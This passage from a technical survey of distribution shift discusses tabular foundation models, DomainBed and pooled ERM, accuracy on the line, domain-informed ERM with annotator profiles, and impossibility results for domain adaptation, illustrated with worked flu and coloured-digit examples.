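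It is harder to explain why Gardner and colleagues found no relation with changes in P(Y|X), in a part of their analysis that they describe as exploratory. One possible reason is that a large change in P(Y|X) need not reduce accuracy, as when coughing becomes a more reliable sign of flu.

The studies also selected different shifts. TableShift's own income task uses a threshold of $56,000 and a shift between regions of the United States, and accuracy fell by only 1.25 points. Liu and colleagues concentrated on pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points.

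TableShift finds a strong correlation between source and target accuracy (0.81), but this is not directly comparable with the weak link for Puerto Rico (an R² of 0.19). The TableShift figure pools all 15 tasks, and a task that is easy on the source is often easy on the target too. The Puerto Rico figure comes from comparing models on one task, which is more relevant to someone choosing a model.

Methods designed for label shift did not close the gaps between source and target accuracy in TableShift, and often lowered both. This is weak evidence against label shift as a cause, because Gardner and colleagues gave the methods no target data. The corrections that worked for flu need at least unlabelled target inputs to estimate the new class frequencies. Other robust methods narrowed the gap mainly by lowering source accuracy, and no method consistently beat ordinary tree ensembles.

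### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained on large collections of tables, many of them synthetic. Given the labelled source rows and a new row, such a model predicts the new row's label without further training. But if the Californian rows have no column for English proficiency, the model has no more information than XGBoost does about how California and Puerto Rico differ.

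Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine tabular foundation models on up to three TableShift tasks. AUROC was generally lower on the target than on the source, by 0.003 to 0.060. As with older methods, models that did better on the source tended to do better on the target.

Loza and colleagues treat one of the tasks, predicting whether borrowers will repay a home equity loan, as label shift. Pure label shift leaves AUROC unchanged, so a lower AUROC there means either that P(X|Y) also changed or that the estimates are imprecise. The source test set had only 278 borrowers, so the estimates could well be imprecise. The largest losses came in another task, predicting high lead levels in children's blood across levels of household poverty.

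*Beyond IID* (2026), a study from several universities and Prior Labs, the company behind the TabPFN models, compares three foundation models with eight other methods on 142 datasets. The foundation models did best on small datasets and on random splits. They fell behind tree ensembles and other neural networks when the test rows came from groups that were absent from training, such as a new hospital or country. Only the older methods had the benefit of tuning.

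DRO may still help the worst-off group when it doesn't help on average. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts TabPFN with DRO and tests it on three moves between Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Average accuracy barely rose, from 78.2% to 78.5%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 64.2% to 68.3%. But worst-group accuracy fell by five points on the move from Massachusetts to Michigan. A second variant improved worst-group accuracy on all three moves, to an average of 76.9%.

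Another approach is to simulate shifts. *TAFFY* (2026) describes a foundation model that uses artificial tables with changes in P(X), P(Y) or P(X|Y). A mild label shift in these tables turns a 50–50 split between two classes into roughly 72–28.

### Missing variables in text

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) applies the same idea to text. Some missing variables are outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. Others are in the text but are lost when a model converts the text into numbers. Importance weights based on those numbers correct only for the part of the shift that the numbers capture.

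Lin and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting error in the estimated target loss:

error ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

Here σ measures how much of the variation in the loss the observed variables leave unexplained, and ν² is the average squared importance weight. One can estimate both from the data. C_Y measures how much the missing variables would improve predictions of the loss, C_D measures how much they would change the importance weights, and ρ measures how closely these two effects coincide. If either C_Y or C_D is zero, the error is zero. This matches the formula for English proficiency, where a missing variable caused error only if it affected the label and its distribution changed among people with the same inputs.

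Adding the limit to the estimated loss gives a worst-case loss, which one can use to evaluate or train a model. But the user has to assume values for ρ, C_Y and C_D, because they depend on unobserved variables. The user can choose plausible values by leaving out some known features and measuring the effect.

The first test of this used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and problems from high school mathematics competitions. The source was MATH, a benchmark that the model had probably seen in training, and the target was a set of altered versions of its problems. Standard adjustment for the observed shift overestimated performance on the target. The overestimate was larger when the alterations changed the logic of a problem than when they changed only surface details such as the numbers.

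They then trained simpler models to minimise the worst-case loss. One task was to predict how positive readers would find a sentence. The writers had intended the source sentences to be more positive than the target ones, but the model was not given this information. The other was to detect hate speech, with comments from Reddit as the source and comments from Gab, another social network, as the target.

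In both cases, assuming somewhat stronger missing variables improved target performance over standard adjustment, but assuming very strong ones made it worse. The best value of ρ · C_Y · C_D was about 0.8 for the sentences and 0.06 for hate speech, so the right amount of caution differed more than tenfold between the two datasets. Both values were found by measuring performance on labelled target data.

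## Pooled training on image benchmarks and on disputed text labels

The income model was trained on data from a single state. Labelled data from several environments can also be used to identify which relations vary between them. Domain generalisation means using such data to predict well in a new environment without any labels from it. Researchers have proposed many methods for this, including IRM and group DRO. The simplest alternative is pooled ERM, which is ERM on the merged data.

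### DomainBed

Early papers on domain generalisation used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing hyperparameters, so their results were hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore introduced DomainBed, a common test with seven datasets and nine algorithms. One of the datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, such as dogs and guitars. Each algorithm trains on three of these styles and then classifies images in the fourth.

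Every method has settings, such as the strength of a penalty, that must be chosen without target labels. DomainBed includes three ways of choosing them: by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, by accuracy on a whole training environment left out of training, and by accuracy in the test environment, which a real user could not measure. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete if it doesn't specify how to choose its settings.

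On held-out training images of the coloured digits, a model that follows colour is right 85% of the time and one that follows shape 75%. The colour model also scores higher when one of the two training environments is left out for validation, because colour is right 80% or 90% of the time there. Even if a method produced the shape model, we would still choose the colour model under either criterion.

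In DomainBed, carefully implemented and tuned pooled ERM performed as well as the best specialised methods, and no algorithm beat it by more than one percentage point. This comparison doesn't measure target regret, because a much better model may exist that none of the methods found.

ERM++ is a later, more thoroughly tuned version of pooled ERM. The 2025 paper on it, quoted by Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) in *Domain Generalization*, reports better results on DomainBed than all recent specialised methods.

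The pretrained network often matters more than the training method. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a pooled classifier trained without sketches correctly classified 79.8% of the PACS sketches with the small version of the image network DINOv2, and 92.3% with the large version. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) asks whether recent gains on these benchmarks come from better methods or only better pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that pretraining and the choice of settings can both leak information about the test environment. It recommends pretraining without labels or not pretraining at all, and testing on several environments.

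### Accuracy on the line

Pooled ERM is hard to beat, perhaps partly because models that do better on the source usually do better on the target too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong correlation between source and target accuracy across many models. The tests included variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, and camera-trap photographs of wildlife.

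The relation is close to a straight line when both accuracies are plotted on a probit scale. The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This spreads out accuracies near 100%, where a gain of one point is harder to achieve. If every model's probit value is 0.5 lower on the target than on the source, all models lose accuracy but keep the same order. A model with 84.1% source accuracy then has 69.1% on the target, and one with 97.7% has 93.3%.

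Choosing a model by source accuracy works well when this pattern holds. The pattern was much weaker for incomes in California and Puerto Rico. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) also reports real datasets on which models with higher source accuracy did worse on the target.

The pattern covers only the models that someone has trained. If all the networks in a comparison rely on the same spurious feature, they can lie on one line even though a model that ignored the feature would be far above it.

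Standard theory does not fully explain how well ERM does on these benchmarks. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) tested a classic theory of domain adaptation on many ERM models and three datasets. The theory did not closely predict how well the models generalised. Some other measures predicted this better, including one based on how uncertain a model's predictions are, but no theory supports them.

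### How far any method can beat pooled ERM

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022) offer a mathematical explanation in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*. They assume covariate shift and treat environments as random draws, just as ordinary learning theory treats examples. The learner gets m examples from each of n environments, and the test environments come from the same distribution as the training environments.

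For typical model classes, the excess risk of pooled ERM in a new environment is at most of order

1/√(mn) + 1/√n.

The first term is the usual error from having only mn examples, and the second is the error from having seen only n environments. With three environments and 1,000 images from each, the terms are 0.02 and 0.58, ignoring constants. Ten times as many images per environment would reduce the first term to 0.006 but leave the second unchanged.

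Gouk and colleagues then prove that the worst-case excess risk of any method is at least of the same order. Part of the proof uses environments that each contain a single example, repeated m times. The learner then has only n distinct examples, however large m is, so no algorithm can do better than it could with n examples.

They also find that ERM matches the best possible method in two narrower settings. In one, any two environments are at most a distance σ apart, and ERM's excess risk is at most σ plus the ordinary sampling error. For example, suppose every hospital treats the same two groups of patients, and the share of each group varies by at most ten percentage points between hospitals. Then σ is 0.1, even if the learner has data from only one hospital.

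In the other setting, no input is more than ρ times as likely in one environment as in another. In this bound, ρ − 1 times the training error replaces the 1/√n term, and it is zero if the model fits the training data perfectly. One environment can then be enough, given sufficient data, which agrees with the earlier results on covariate shift.

These theorems explain why no general-purpose method can have a much better guarantee than ERM under covariate shift. They don't explain the near-ties on DomainBed, because a limit for the hardest problem gives little information about how methods compare on easier ones. With three training environments, the bound also allows almost any error. The theorems don't apply to conditional shift, where a method that uses more information than pooled ERM might do substantially better.

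### Correlations that do not reverse

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are at fault. Many DomainBed methods aim to ignore spurious features, but a benchmark can show the benefit only if relying on those features hurts performance in the target. The researchers derive necessary and sufficient conditions for this harm and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. In an earlier version of the argument, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) say that the spurious correlation must reverse in the target or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

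We can work out what "sufficiently" means for the coloured digits. Suppose a model follows colour on a share t of the images, chosen at random, and shape on the rest. If colour is right with probability q in the target, the model's accuracy is

- source: 0.75 + 0.10t
- target: 0.75 + (q − 0.75)t.

If q is 0.80, each extra point of source accuracy adds half a point of target accuracy, so the model that relies most on colour does best. If q is 0.10, each extra point lowers target accuracy by 6.5 points. The effect changes sign at q = 0.75, where colour is exactly as reliable as shape. A benchmark in which colour's reliability fell from 85% to 80% would contain a shift in the spurious correlation, but a method that ignored colour would still score lower than ERM.

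Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line, so they consider those datasets unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They suggest looking for natural events that break a correlation, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger of spurious correlations with a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many patients in the data already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis to treat the condition. A model that relies on the tube can miss patients who have not yet been treated.

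These benchmarks may still be representative of what usually happens. If correlations rarely reverse between real hospitals or cameras, pooled ERM is a reasonable default, even though the benchmarks are poor tests of robustness. The audit can't establish how common reversals are in practice, since it covers the datasets that researchers happened to collect.

Zhu and colleagues have a different explanation: the image benchmarks are mostly covariate shift, so one classifier can be right in every environment. For example, a dog has the same label in a photograph and in a sketch. *OoD Bench* (2022) partly supports this. It separates datasets where mainly the kind of image changes from those where a correlation changes, such as coloured MNIST, and notes that most research had focused on the first group.

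Covariate shift does not guarantee that ERM will succeed, however. Waterbirds is also close to covariate shift, yet ERM did badly on its smallest group. It is also not obvious why a model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons should recognise sketches, which look different from all of them. Pretraining probably supplies much of what these training images lack, which would explain why the choice of network matters so much.

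### What the average hides

A strong correlation over a whole test set can conceal a group of images for which the opposite holds. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such groups. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the source, and measure the source accuracy of each.
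2. Record which target images each model classifies correctly.
3. Give every target image a selection weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between source accuracy and accuracy on the selected images as low as possible, with a penalty that keeps the number of selected images near a chosen size.
4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

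For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The correlation was positive on every full test set.

| Dataset | Task | Target examples | Largest subset | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | Tumour in tissue | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
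| VLCS | Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | Tumour in tissue | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | Animals in camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full target and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. The subset had almost the same share of healthy patients as the full set, so a change in class frequencies does not explain the difference. The share of patients in the category "Pleural Other" was higher, at 68% compared with 61% in the full set. In Terra Incognita, the selected images included bobcats partly hidden or photographed in infrared, and tended to exclude those in the centre of a daylight picture.

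The correlation stayed positive on random subsets. It was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not produce the negative correlation. The negative correlation weakened but remained when the selection and the final test used different families of networks.

The table gives the size of each subset, not the number of images in it on which better models do worse. The correlation is for average accuracy over the subset, so in a subset of 55,000 X-rays, a minority of such images can outweigh many on which all models do about equally well. The correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy is lost.

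Wrong labels, like spurious features, could also cause the negative correlation, because a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often. The near-zero result for the most misclassified images is evidence against this explanation, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from wrong labels. Independently checking the labels in the selected subsets would help separate the two causes.

The subsets still matter to someone whose patients resemble them, because the model with the highest source accuracy could be one of the worst for those patients. The small subset in PACS also suggests that this dataset is poorly suited to detecting harm from spurious features, which may be why specialised methods gain so little on it.

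### Giving the model domain information

Most domain generalisation methods, like pooled ERM, produce a model that takes only the input. Zhu and colleagues argue that under conditional shift the model should also take information about the environment. Their method, domain-informed ERM, minimises the same average loss as pooled ERM, but each example comes with a description M of its environment, and the user supplies the description of the new environment at test time.

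They compare the lowest possible error with three levels of information:

- R_pool, when the model sees only the input X.
- R_DG, when it sees X and the description M.
- R_full, when it sees X and knows exactly which environment D the input comes from.

More information cannot raise the lowest possible error, so

R_pool ≥ R_DG ≥ R_full.

Suppose people are labelling a sentence about old age as positive or negative, and each person is an environment. Half of them are older and half are younger. Of the older annotators, 80% call the sentence positive, but only 30% of the younger ones do. Without information about the annotator, the best prediction is "positive", which is wrong 45% of the time. With the age group as M, the best predictions are "positive" for older annotators and "negative" for younger ones, and the error is 25%. If each person would always give this sentence the same label,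 a model given the annotator's identity could predict every label.

The gain from M depends on how often the informed prediction differs from the pooled one, and on how clear the better answer is. Zhu and colleagues measure clarity by the margin, the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely, given X and M. In the example, the margin is 0.6 for older annotators and 0.4 for younger ones. They assume that the margin is always at least γ. They also assume that two descriptions drawn at random for the same input lead to different predictions with probability at least ε. Then

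R_pool − R_DG ≥ γε/2.

Here γ is 0.4 and ε is 0.5, so the guaranteed gain is 10 percentage points. The actual gain is 20.

To prove this, let π be the share of descriptions, for a given input, for which the informed prediction agrees with the pooled one. The two then differ with probability 1 − π. Two random descriptions both agree with the pooled prediction with probability π², so they lead to different predictions with probability at most 1 − π² = (1 + π)(1 − π) ≤ 2(1 − π). The informed and pooled predictions therefore differ at least half as often as two informed predictions do, and each difference adds at least γ to the pooled model's loss.

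A change in P(Y|X) does not guarantee a gain. If 60% of the younger annotators had called the sentence positive, the best prediction would be "positive" for everyone, and knowing the age group would not reduce the error.

Under covariate shift, the best prediction for an input is the same in every environment, so the gain is zero. A description of the environment can still help a narrow model class. Suppose the inputs in one environment lie between 0 and 2, with label 1 above 1, and those in another lie between 4 and 6, with label 1 above 5. A classifier with a single threshold can classify all inputs correctly in only one of the environments. If 60% of examples come from the first, its lowest error is 20%. If the threshold can depend on the environment, the error is zero. A richer class could use both thresholds without the description, since the inputs don't overlap. Zhu and colleagues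 prove that the advantage disappears as the model class grows to include all possible rules.

When no description is available, a sample of unlabelled inputs from the new environment can serve as M. The correction for label shift can be seen as an example, since we inferred how common flu was, and therefore which rule to use, from the share of people who cough.

The shift in the coloured digits can also be detected from unlabelled images, because colour and shape point to the same label in 65% and 70% of images in the two training environments but in only 30% of test images. But the model would have to extrapolate to 30% from training on only 65% and 70%. The theory of Zhu and colleagues doesn't guarantee that this will work, because it assumes that training and test environments come from the same distribution.

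### Annotators who disagree

Zhu and colleagues got their most striking result on sentiment labels, which used a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The training data contain 59,235 labels from 1,481 annotators, and the test data 1,419 labels from 878 annotators. Four or five people labelled each sentence, and they often disagreed. Zhu and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict each person's label. For domain-informed ERM, they added to each sentence a twelve-item profile of the annotator, with details such as age, income, education and politics.

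| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 49.1% |
| IRM | 48.1% |
| Group DRO | 49.1% |
| A learned vector for each annotator | 64.6% |
| Domain-informed ERM | 90.5% |

IRM and group DRO use environment labels during training, but the resulting model takes only the sentence as input, so it makes the same prediction for everyone. This limits its accuracy when people disagree about the label.

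However, the test annotators also appear in the training set. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which developed the method with learned vectors, used the same dataset and reports that it has 1,481 annotators in total. The training set has the same number, so it must include all 878 test annotators. The paper also states that its own training and test sets share annotators.

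This changes the meaning of the 90.5%. Many combinations of twelve items are probably unique among 1,481 people, so a profile can often identify an annotator. The model could then learn that person's habits from their roughly 40 training labels. The experiment is therefore closer to R_full, where the model is given the environment, than to R_DG, where it is given only a description of a new one.

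Results for new annotators are much less encouraging. When Deng and colleagues put different people in the training and test sets, a model that saw only the text was right 43.9% of the time, while their three models with information about annotators scored between 37.0% and 40.8%. Those three models learned their vectors from each person's own labels, so they had no useful information about a new person. A model given demographic profiles could in principle apply what it learned from similar people, but Zhu and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this.

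Recognising the annotator may not explain the whole gain. Deng and colleagues' models were also given the annotator's identity, but the best reached only 69.8%. Randomly swapping the profiles between annotators, and keeping the swapped profiles in both training and testing, would help show what the profiles contribute. They would still identify people just as well but would no longer describe them. If accuracy stayed near 90%, the demographic content would not be the reason for the gain.

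In a simpler version of the experiment, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a small classifier on its output. With a linear classifier, the profile raised accuracy by less than one point, from 45.9% to 46.4% with one language model and from 43.1% to 43.9% with another. With a small neural network, the profile raised accuracy from 55.1% to 78.5% and from 53.9% to 83.4%, respectively. A linear classifier can use a profile only to make some labels more likely for every sentence, for example because a person is generally more positive. The large gains therefore depend on how particular people respond to particular sentences.

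### New reviewers and new image styles

A second experiment by Zhu and colleagues does use new environments. The task is to predict the star ratings of Amazon product reviews, and each reviewer is an environment. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 others. The description of each reviewer is 20 of that person's other reviews, without their ratings.

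Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%. For the reviewer at the tenth percentile of accuracy, it rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. The average gain is about the same size as the stated uncertainty of the pooled result, 1.1 points over three runs. Most versions with frozen language models also gained around a point or less, so the benefit seems real but small.

Reviewers may still differ a lot in how they rate, but in ways that don't show in their writing. In that case, R_DG would be close to R_pool but far above R_full. A few rated reviews from each new person might help more than 20 unrated ones, although the task would then have target labels.

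For PACS, Zhu and colleagues described each style in a few words, such as "a pencil sketch", and trained linear classifiers on the output of frozen image networks. Because they regard PACS as covariate shift, they expected any gain from the descriptions to shrink with more powerful networks. The table gives average accuracy over the four held-out styles. The last column, calculated from their results, shows the share of the pooled model's errors that the descriptions removed.

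| Image network | Pooled ERM | Domain-informed ERM | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smallest | 95.0% | 95.4% | 8% |
| CLIP, largest | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0% |
| DINOv2, smallest | 87.6% | 89.0% | 11% |
| DINOv2, largest | 96.1% | 96.3% | 7% |
| DINOv3, smallest | 91.7% | 93.3% | 20% |
| DINOv3, largest | 95.4% | 96.2% | 17% |

As predicted, the gain in points is smaller for the largest network in every family, but this is partly because a better network leaves fewer errors to remove. For DINOv3, the description removed nearly the same share of errors with the largest network as with the smallest. The medium-sized DINOv3 network, which is not in the table, gained the most of all, from 91.3% to 94.0%, mainly because its accuracy on photographs rose from 79.6% to 90.8%. The results are therefore consistent with the theory for CLIP and DINOv2 but support it only weakly for DINOv3.

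## What the cases show about choosing a method

Knowing the type of shift is not enough to predict whether ERM will fail. The fitted-line, bird and image-style cases all involved covariate shift or something close to it, but ERM performed differently in each.

| Case | What changed | Did the best source model stay the best? | Did ERM fail? | What the remedy needs | How the remedy fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
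| Line fitted to a curve | Distribution of inputs | Only if the class contains the true function | Yes, even with unlimited data | A wider class, or target inputs for importance weights | Source and target overlap too little |
| Rarer flu | Class frequencies | No, once flu is rare enough | Yes, even with unlimited data | The new flu rate, or target inputs to estimate it | The symptoms of flu change too |
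| Birds and backgrounds | Mix of groups | Nearly, because the bird determines the label | Yes, but only with limited data | Group labels | A group has no examples, or the network memorises them |
| Coloured digits | Relation between colour and label | No | Yes, even with unlimited data | Environment labels | There are too few environments |
| Income in Puerto Rico | Relation between recorded inputs and income | Probably not | Probably, even with unlimited data | The missing variable, or target labels | The added variable is not the one that matters |
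| Image styles | Style of the picture | Probably | Little sign of it | Better pretraining | A spurious correlation reverses in the target |
| Disputed text labels | Who labels the text | No single prediction suits everyone | Yes, even with unlimited data | A description of the annotator | New annotators differ in ways the description misses |

More source data of the same kind would have fixed only the bird networks. The remedies for the other clear failures need information that pooled ERM does not use, except for the curve, which could be fitted with a wider hypothesis class.

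### What unlabelled inputs cannot settle

Unlabelled target inputs can show that P(X) has changed, but not whether P(Y|X) has. Suppose 12.5% of the patients at a new clinic cough, compared with 20% in the source. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Chance of flu given a cough | Error of "cough means flu" | Error of "never flu" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with coughs visit the clinic (covariate shift) | 0.60 | 13.75% | 16.25% |
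| Flu is rarer (label shift) | 0.24 | 11.5% | 5% |
| A new strain causes fewer coughs (conditional shift) | 0.36 | 23.5% | 20% |

The source data and the target inputs are the same in every row, so an algorithm given only these must return the same rule for every row. But "cough means flu" is the better rule under covariate shift, and "never flu" is better under the other two explanations.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) makes the same argument about estimating a model's accuracy. If we know that the shift is a covariate shift, we can calculate from unlabelled inputs that "cough means flu" has an error of 13.75%. If we know that it is a label shift, we can calculate that the error is 11.5%. If we don't know which assumption holds, no single method can give the right answer in both cases.

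Importance weighting can increase the target error for the same reason. When we fitted a line to y = x², weighting lowered the target error from 0.49 to 0.19. Suppose that in the target y is 3 instead of 4 at x = 2. The labelled source data and the target inputs are the same as before, but weighting now raises the target error from 0.09 to 0.45. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that weighting can greatly help in one task and do great harm in another, even when the two tasks look identical without target labels.

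They also prove that covariate shift is a weak assumption on its own. Even if P(Y|X) is fixed, an algorithm without target labels has no general guarantee unless the source and target inputs are similar and some model in the class does well on both. Positive results such as those of Ge and colleagues assume more about the model class. Ben-David and Urner add, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that even under the strong assumption that a small class contains a perfect model for the target, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs.

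Someone without target labels can still compare the possible regrets. Across the three explanations, the regret is at most 6.5 points for "cough means flu" and 2.5 for "never flu". "Never flu" is therefore the safer choice if these are the only explanations and both kinds of error are equally bad. But the target inputs would also fit a strain where 90% of coughers have flu, and then "never flu" would have a regret of 10 points.

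We can learn much more from a few labels. If we test 30 coughers at the clinic, we expect about 18 to have flu under covariate shift and about 7 under label shift. If we choose covariate shift when at least 13 have flu, and label shift otherwise, the chance of error is about 2% whichever of the two is true.

### A general bound on target error

The best-known general result about learning on one distribution and predicting on another comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For yes-or-no classification, and leaving out the sampling error, every model h in the class satisfies

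target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

Here d measures how far apart the source and target inputs are, relative to the model class. Any two models in the class may give different predictions on some inputs, and the share of such inputs can differ between the source and the target. The largest difference in that share, over all pairs of models, is ½d. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class achieves.

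To see why the bound holds, let h* be the model that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target inputs on which h and h* disagree. This share is at most ½d higher than the share of source inputs on which they disagree. They can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong, so the source share is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

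Any two of the four flu rules disagree on the coughers, on the non-coughers or on everyone, so ½d is simply the change in the share of coughers. For the rule "cough means flu", with a source error of 16%, the three original flu targets give:

| Target | ½d | λ | Bound on target error | True target error | Bound on target regret | True target regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 30 points | 41% | 87% | 25% | 60 points | 0 |
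| Label shift | 7.5 points | 25% | 48.5% | 11.5% | 42 points | 6.5 points |
| Conditional shift | 0 | 42% | 58% | 30% | 28 points | 8 points |

The regret column uses a version of the bound in *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024). Apart from sampling error, this bound limits ERM's target regret to twice the average change in P(Y|X) plus twice the distance between the input distributions. Both bounds are highest for the covariate-shift target, where ERM has no regret. They are valid, but they would mislead someone who used them to decide whether to replace ERM.

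We can estimate the source error from labelled source data, and d from unlabelled inputs by measuring how well a classifier can tell source from target. But estimating λ requires target labels, because it includes a target error. At the clinic where 12.5% of patients cough, the source error is 16% and ½d is 7.5 points under all three explanations, but λ is about 30% under covariate shift, 25% under label shift and 40% with the new strain. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small, because otherwise no model does well on both distributions and we cannot expect training on the source to produce a good target model.

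### When matching features raises the error

The bound motivated a popular approach that needs no target labels. A network learns features that predict the source labels well and have the same distribution in source and target, which makes the first two terms small. The domain-adversarial network (DANN) from the satellite example works this way. However, λ also depends on the features, and matching their distributions can increase it.

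If flu falls from 20% of source patients to 5% of target patients, features matched across the two groups make some healthy target patients look like flu patients, as in RLSbench. A rule on these features that is right for every source patient predicts flu for 20% of target patients, so at least 15% of target patients are wrongly diagnosed with flu. This happens even when a rule on the original inputs could diagnose every patient correctly.

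Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version for two classes:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)².

D_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the class frequencies in source and target, and D_Z is the same distance between the feature distributions. Both range from 0 to 1. The bound applies when D_Y is at least as large as D_Z. In the flu example it gives 2%, much less than the 15% we get by counting, but it also applies when the feature distributions match only partly.

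Matching can fail even when class frequencies are equal. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −½, while target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 1½. A rule that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½, and 0 elsewhere, is right on both. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes the two sets match perfectly, both spread evenly between 0 and 1, but their labels are now reversed. Any rule that uses the new inputs is wrong at each point for either the source or the target, but not both, so its source and target errors add up to 100%.

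Their experiments used DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) also gives examples where the source and target inputs partly overlap and ERM on the source alone does better than matching features.

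Matching feature distributions can still work. In *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020) write the target risk of the best source predictor on given features as the exact sum of the source risk, the effect of a changed relation between features and label, and the effect of a changed distribution of features. DANN is designed to reduce only the effect of the feature distribution, while IRM addresses only the relation between features and label. DANN succeeds when the source is MNIST and the target is the same digits on coloured backgrounds, because the features that match across the two also have the same relation to the label. We cannot tell in advance from unlabelled inputs whether a new task is like this one or like the one with reversed labels.

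### Models of mixed shift

Several models allow more than one factor to change. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) assume that some features Z have the same P(Z|Y) in source and target, even if P(X|Y) differs. For example, two sets of handwritten digits may look different as images but have similar contours. Under this generalised label shift, the source and target errors of a classifier on Z add up to at most twice its error on the source class it classifies worst.

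To fix this, they weight the source classes before matching the features. In the last flu example, flu patients would count for 5% of the weighted source, so a perfect rule would no longer conflict with the match. They estimate the class weights from the confusion matrix, as in black-box shift estimation. On digit datasets whose source classes they had made unequal, the weighting raised DANN's accuracy by 9.3 points, from 83.2%. With the original, fairly balanced classes, the gain was under two points.

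These accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because Tachet des Combes and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached at any point in training. In their theory, a perfect match guarantees generalised label shift if each class also occupies its own region of the feature space, and that region is the same in source and target. The example with reversed labels violates this condition even though its features match perfectly.

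*Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* (2022) introduced the family of shifts in which the importance weight is a factor for the input times a factor for the label, and shows that it includes generalised label shift. The factor for the input is the same for both labels, so it cancels when we compute the odds. For every input,

target odds of flu = v × source odds of flu,

where v is the factor for flu divided by the factor for no flu. At the clinic where 12.5% cough, v is 1 under covariate shift and 0.21 under label shift. Every other positive v also fits the target inputs, because we can always choose the factor for coughing to give the right share of coughers. The source odds of flu for a cougher are 1.5, so "cough means flu" is the better rule only if v is above two thirds. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) shows more generally that target inputs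 alone don't determine the shift.

Tasche therefore adds the constraint that the factor for each label equals the ratio of its target frequency to its source frequency, and uses an extension of the EM algorithm for label shift to look for a solution. In the flu example, this constraint reduces the problem to pure label shift, so the missing information is assumed.

A few target labels make the model more useful because the same v applies to every patient, so labels for coughers also provide information about everyone else. If 24% of the labelled coughers have flu, v is 0.21, and a patient without a cough has a 2.3% chance of flu. This inference would be wrong for the new strain, which lowers the odds of flu for coughers and raises them for other patients.

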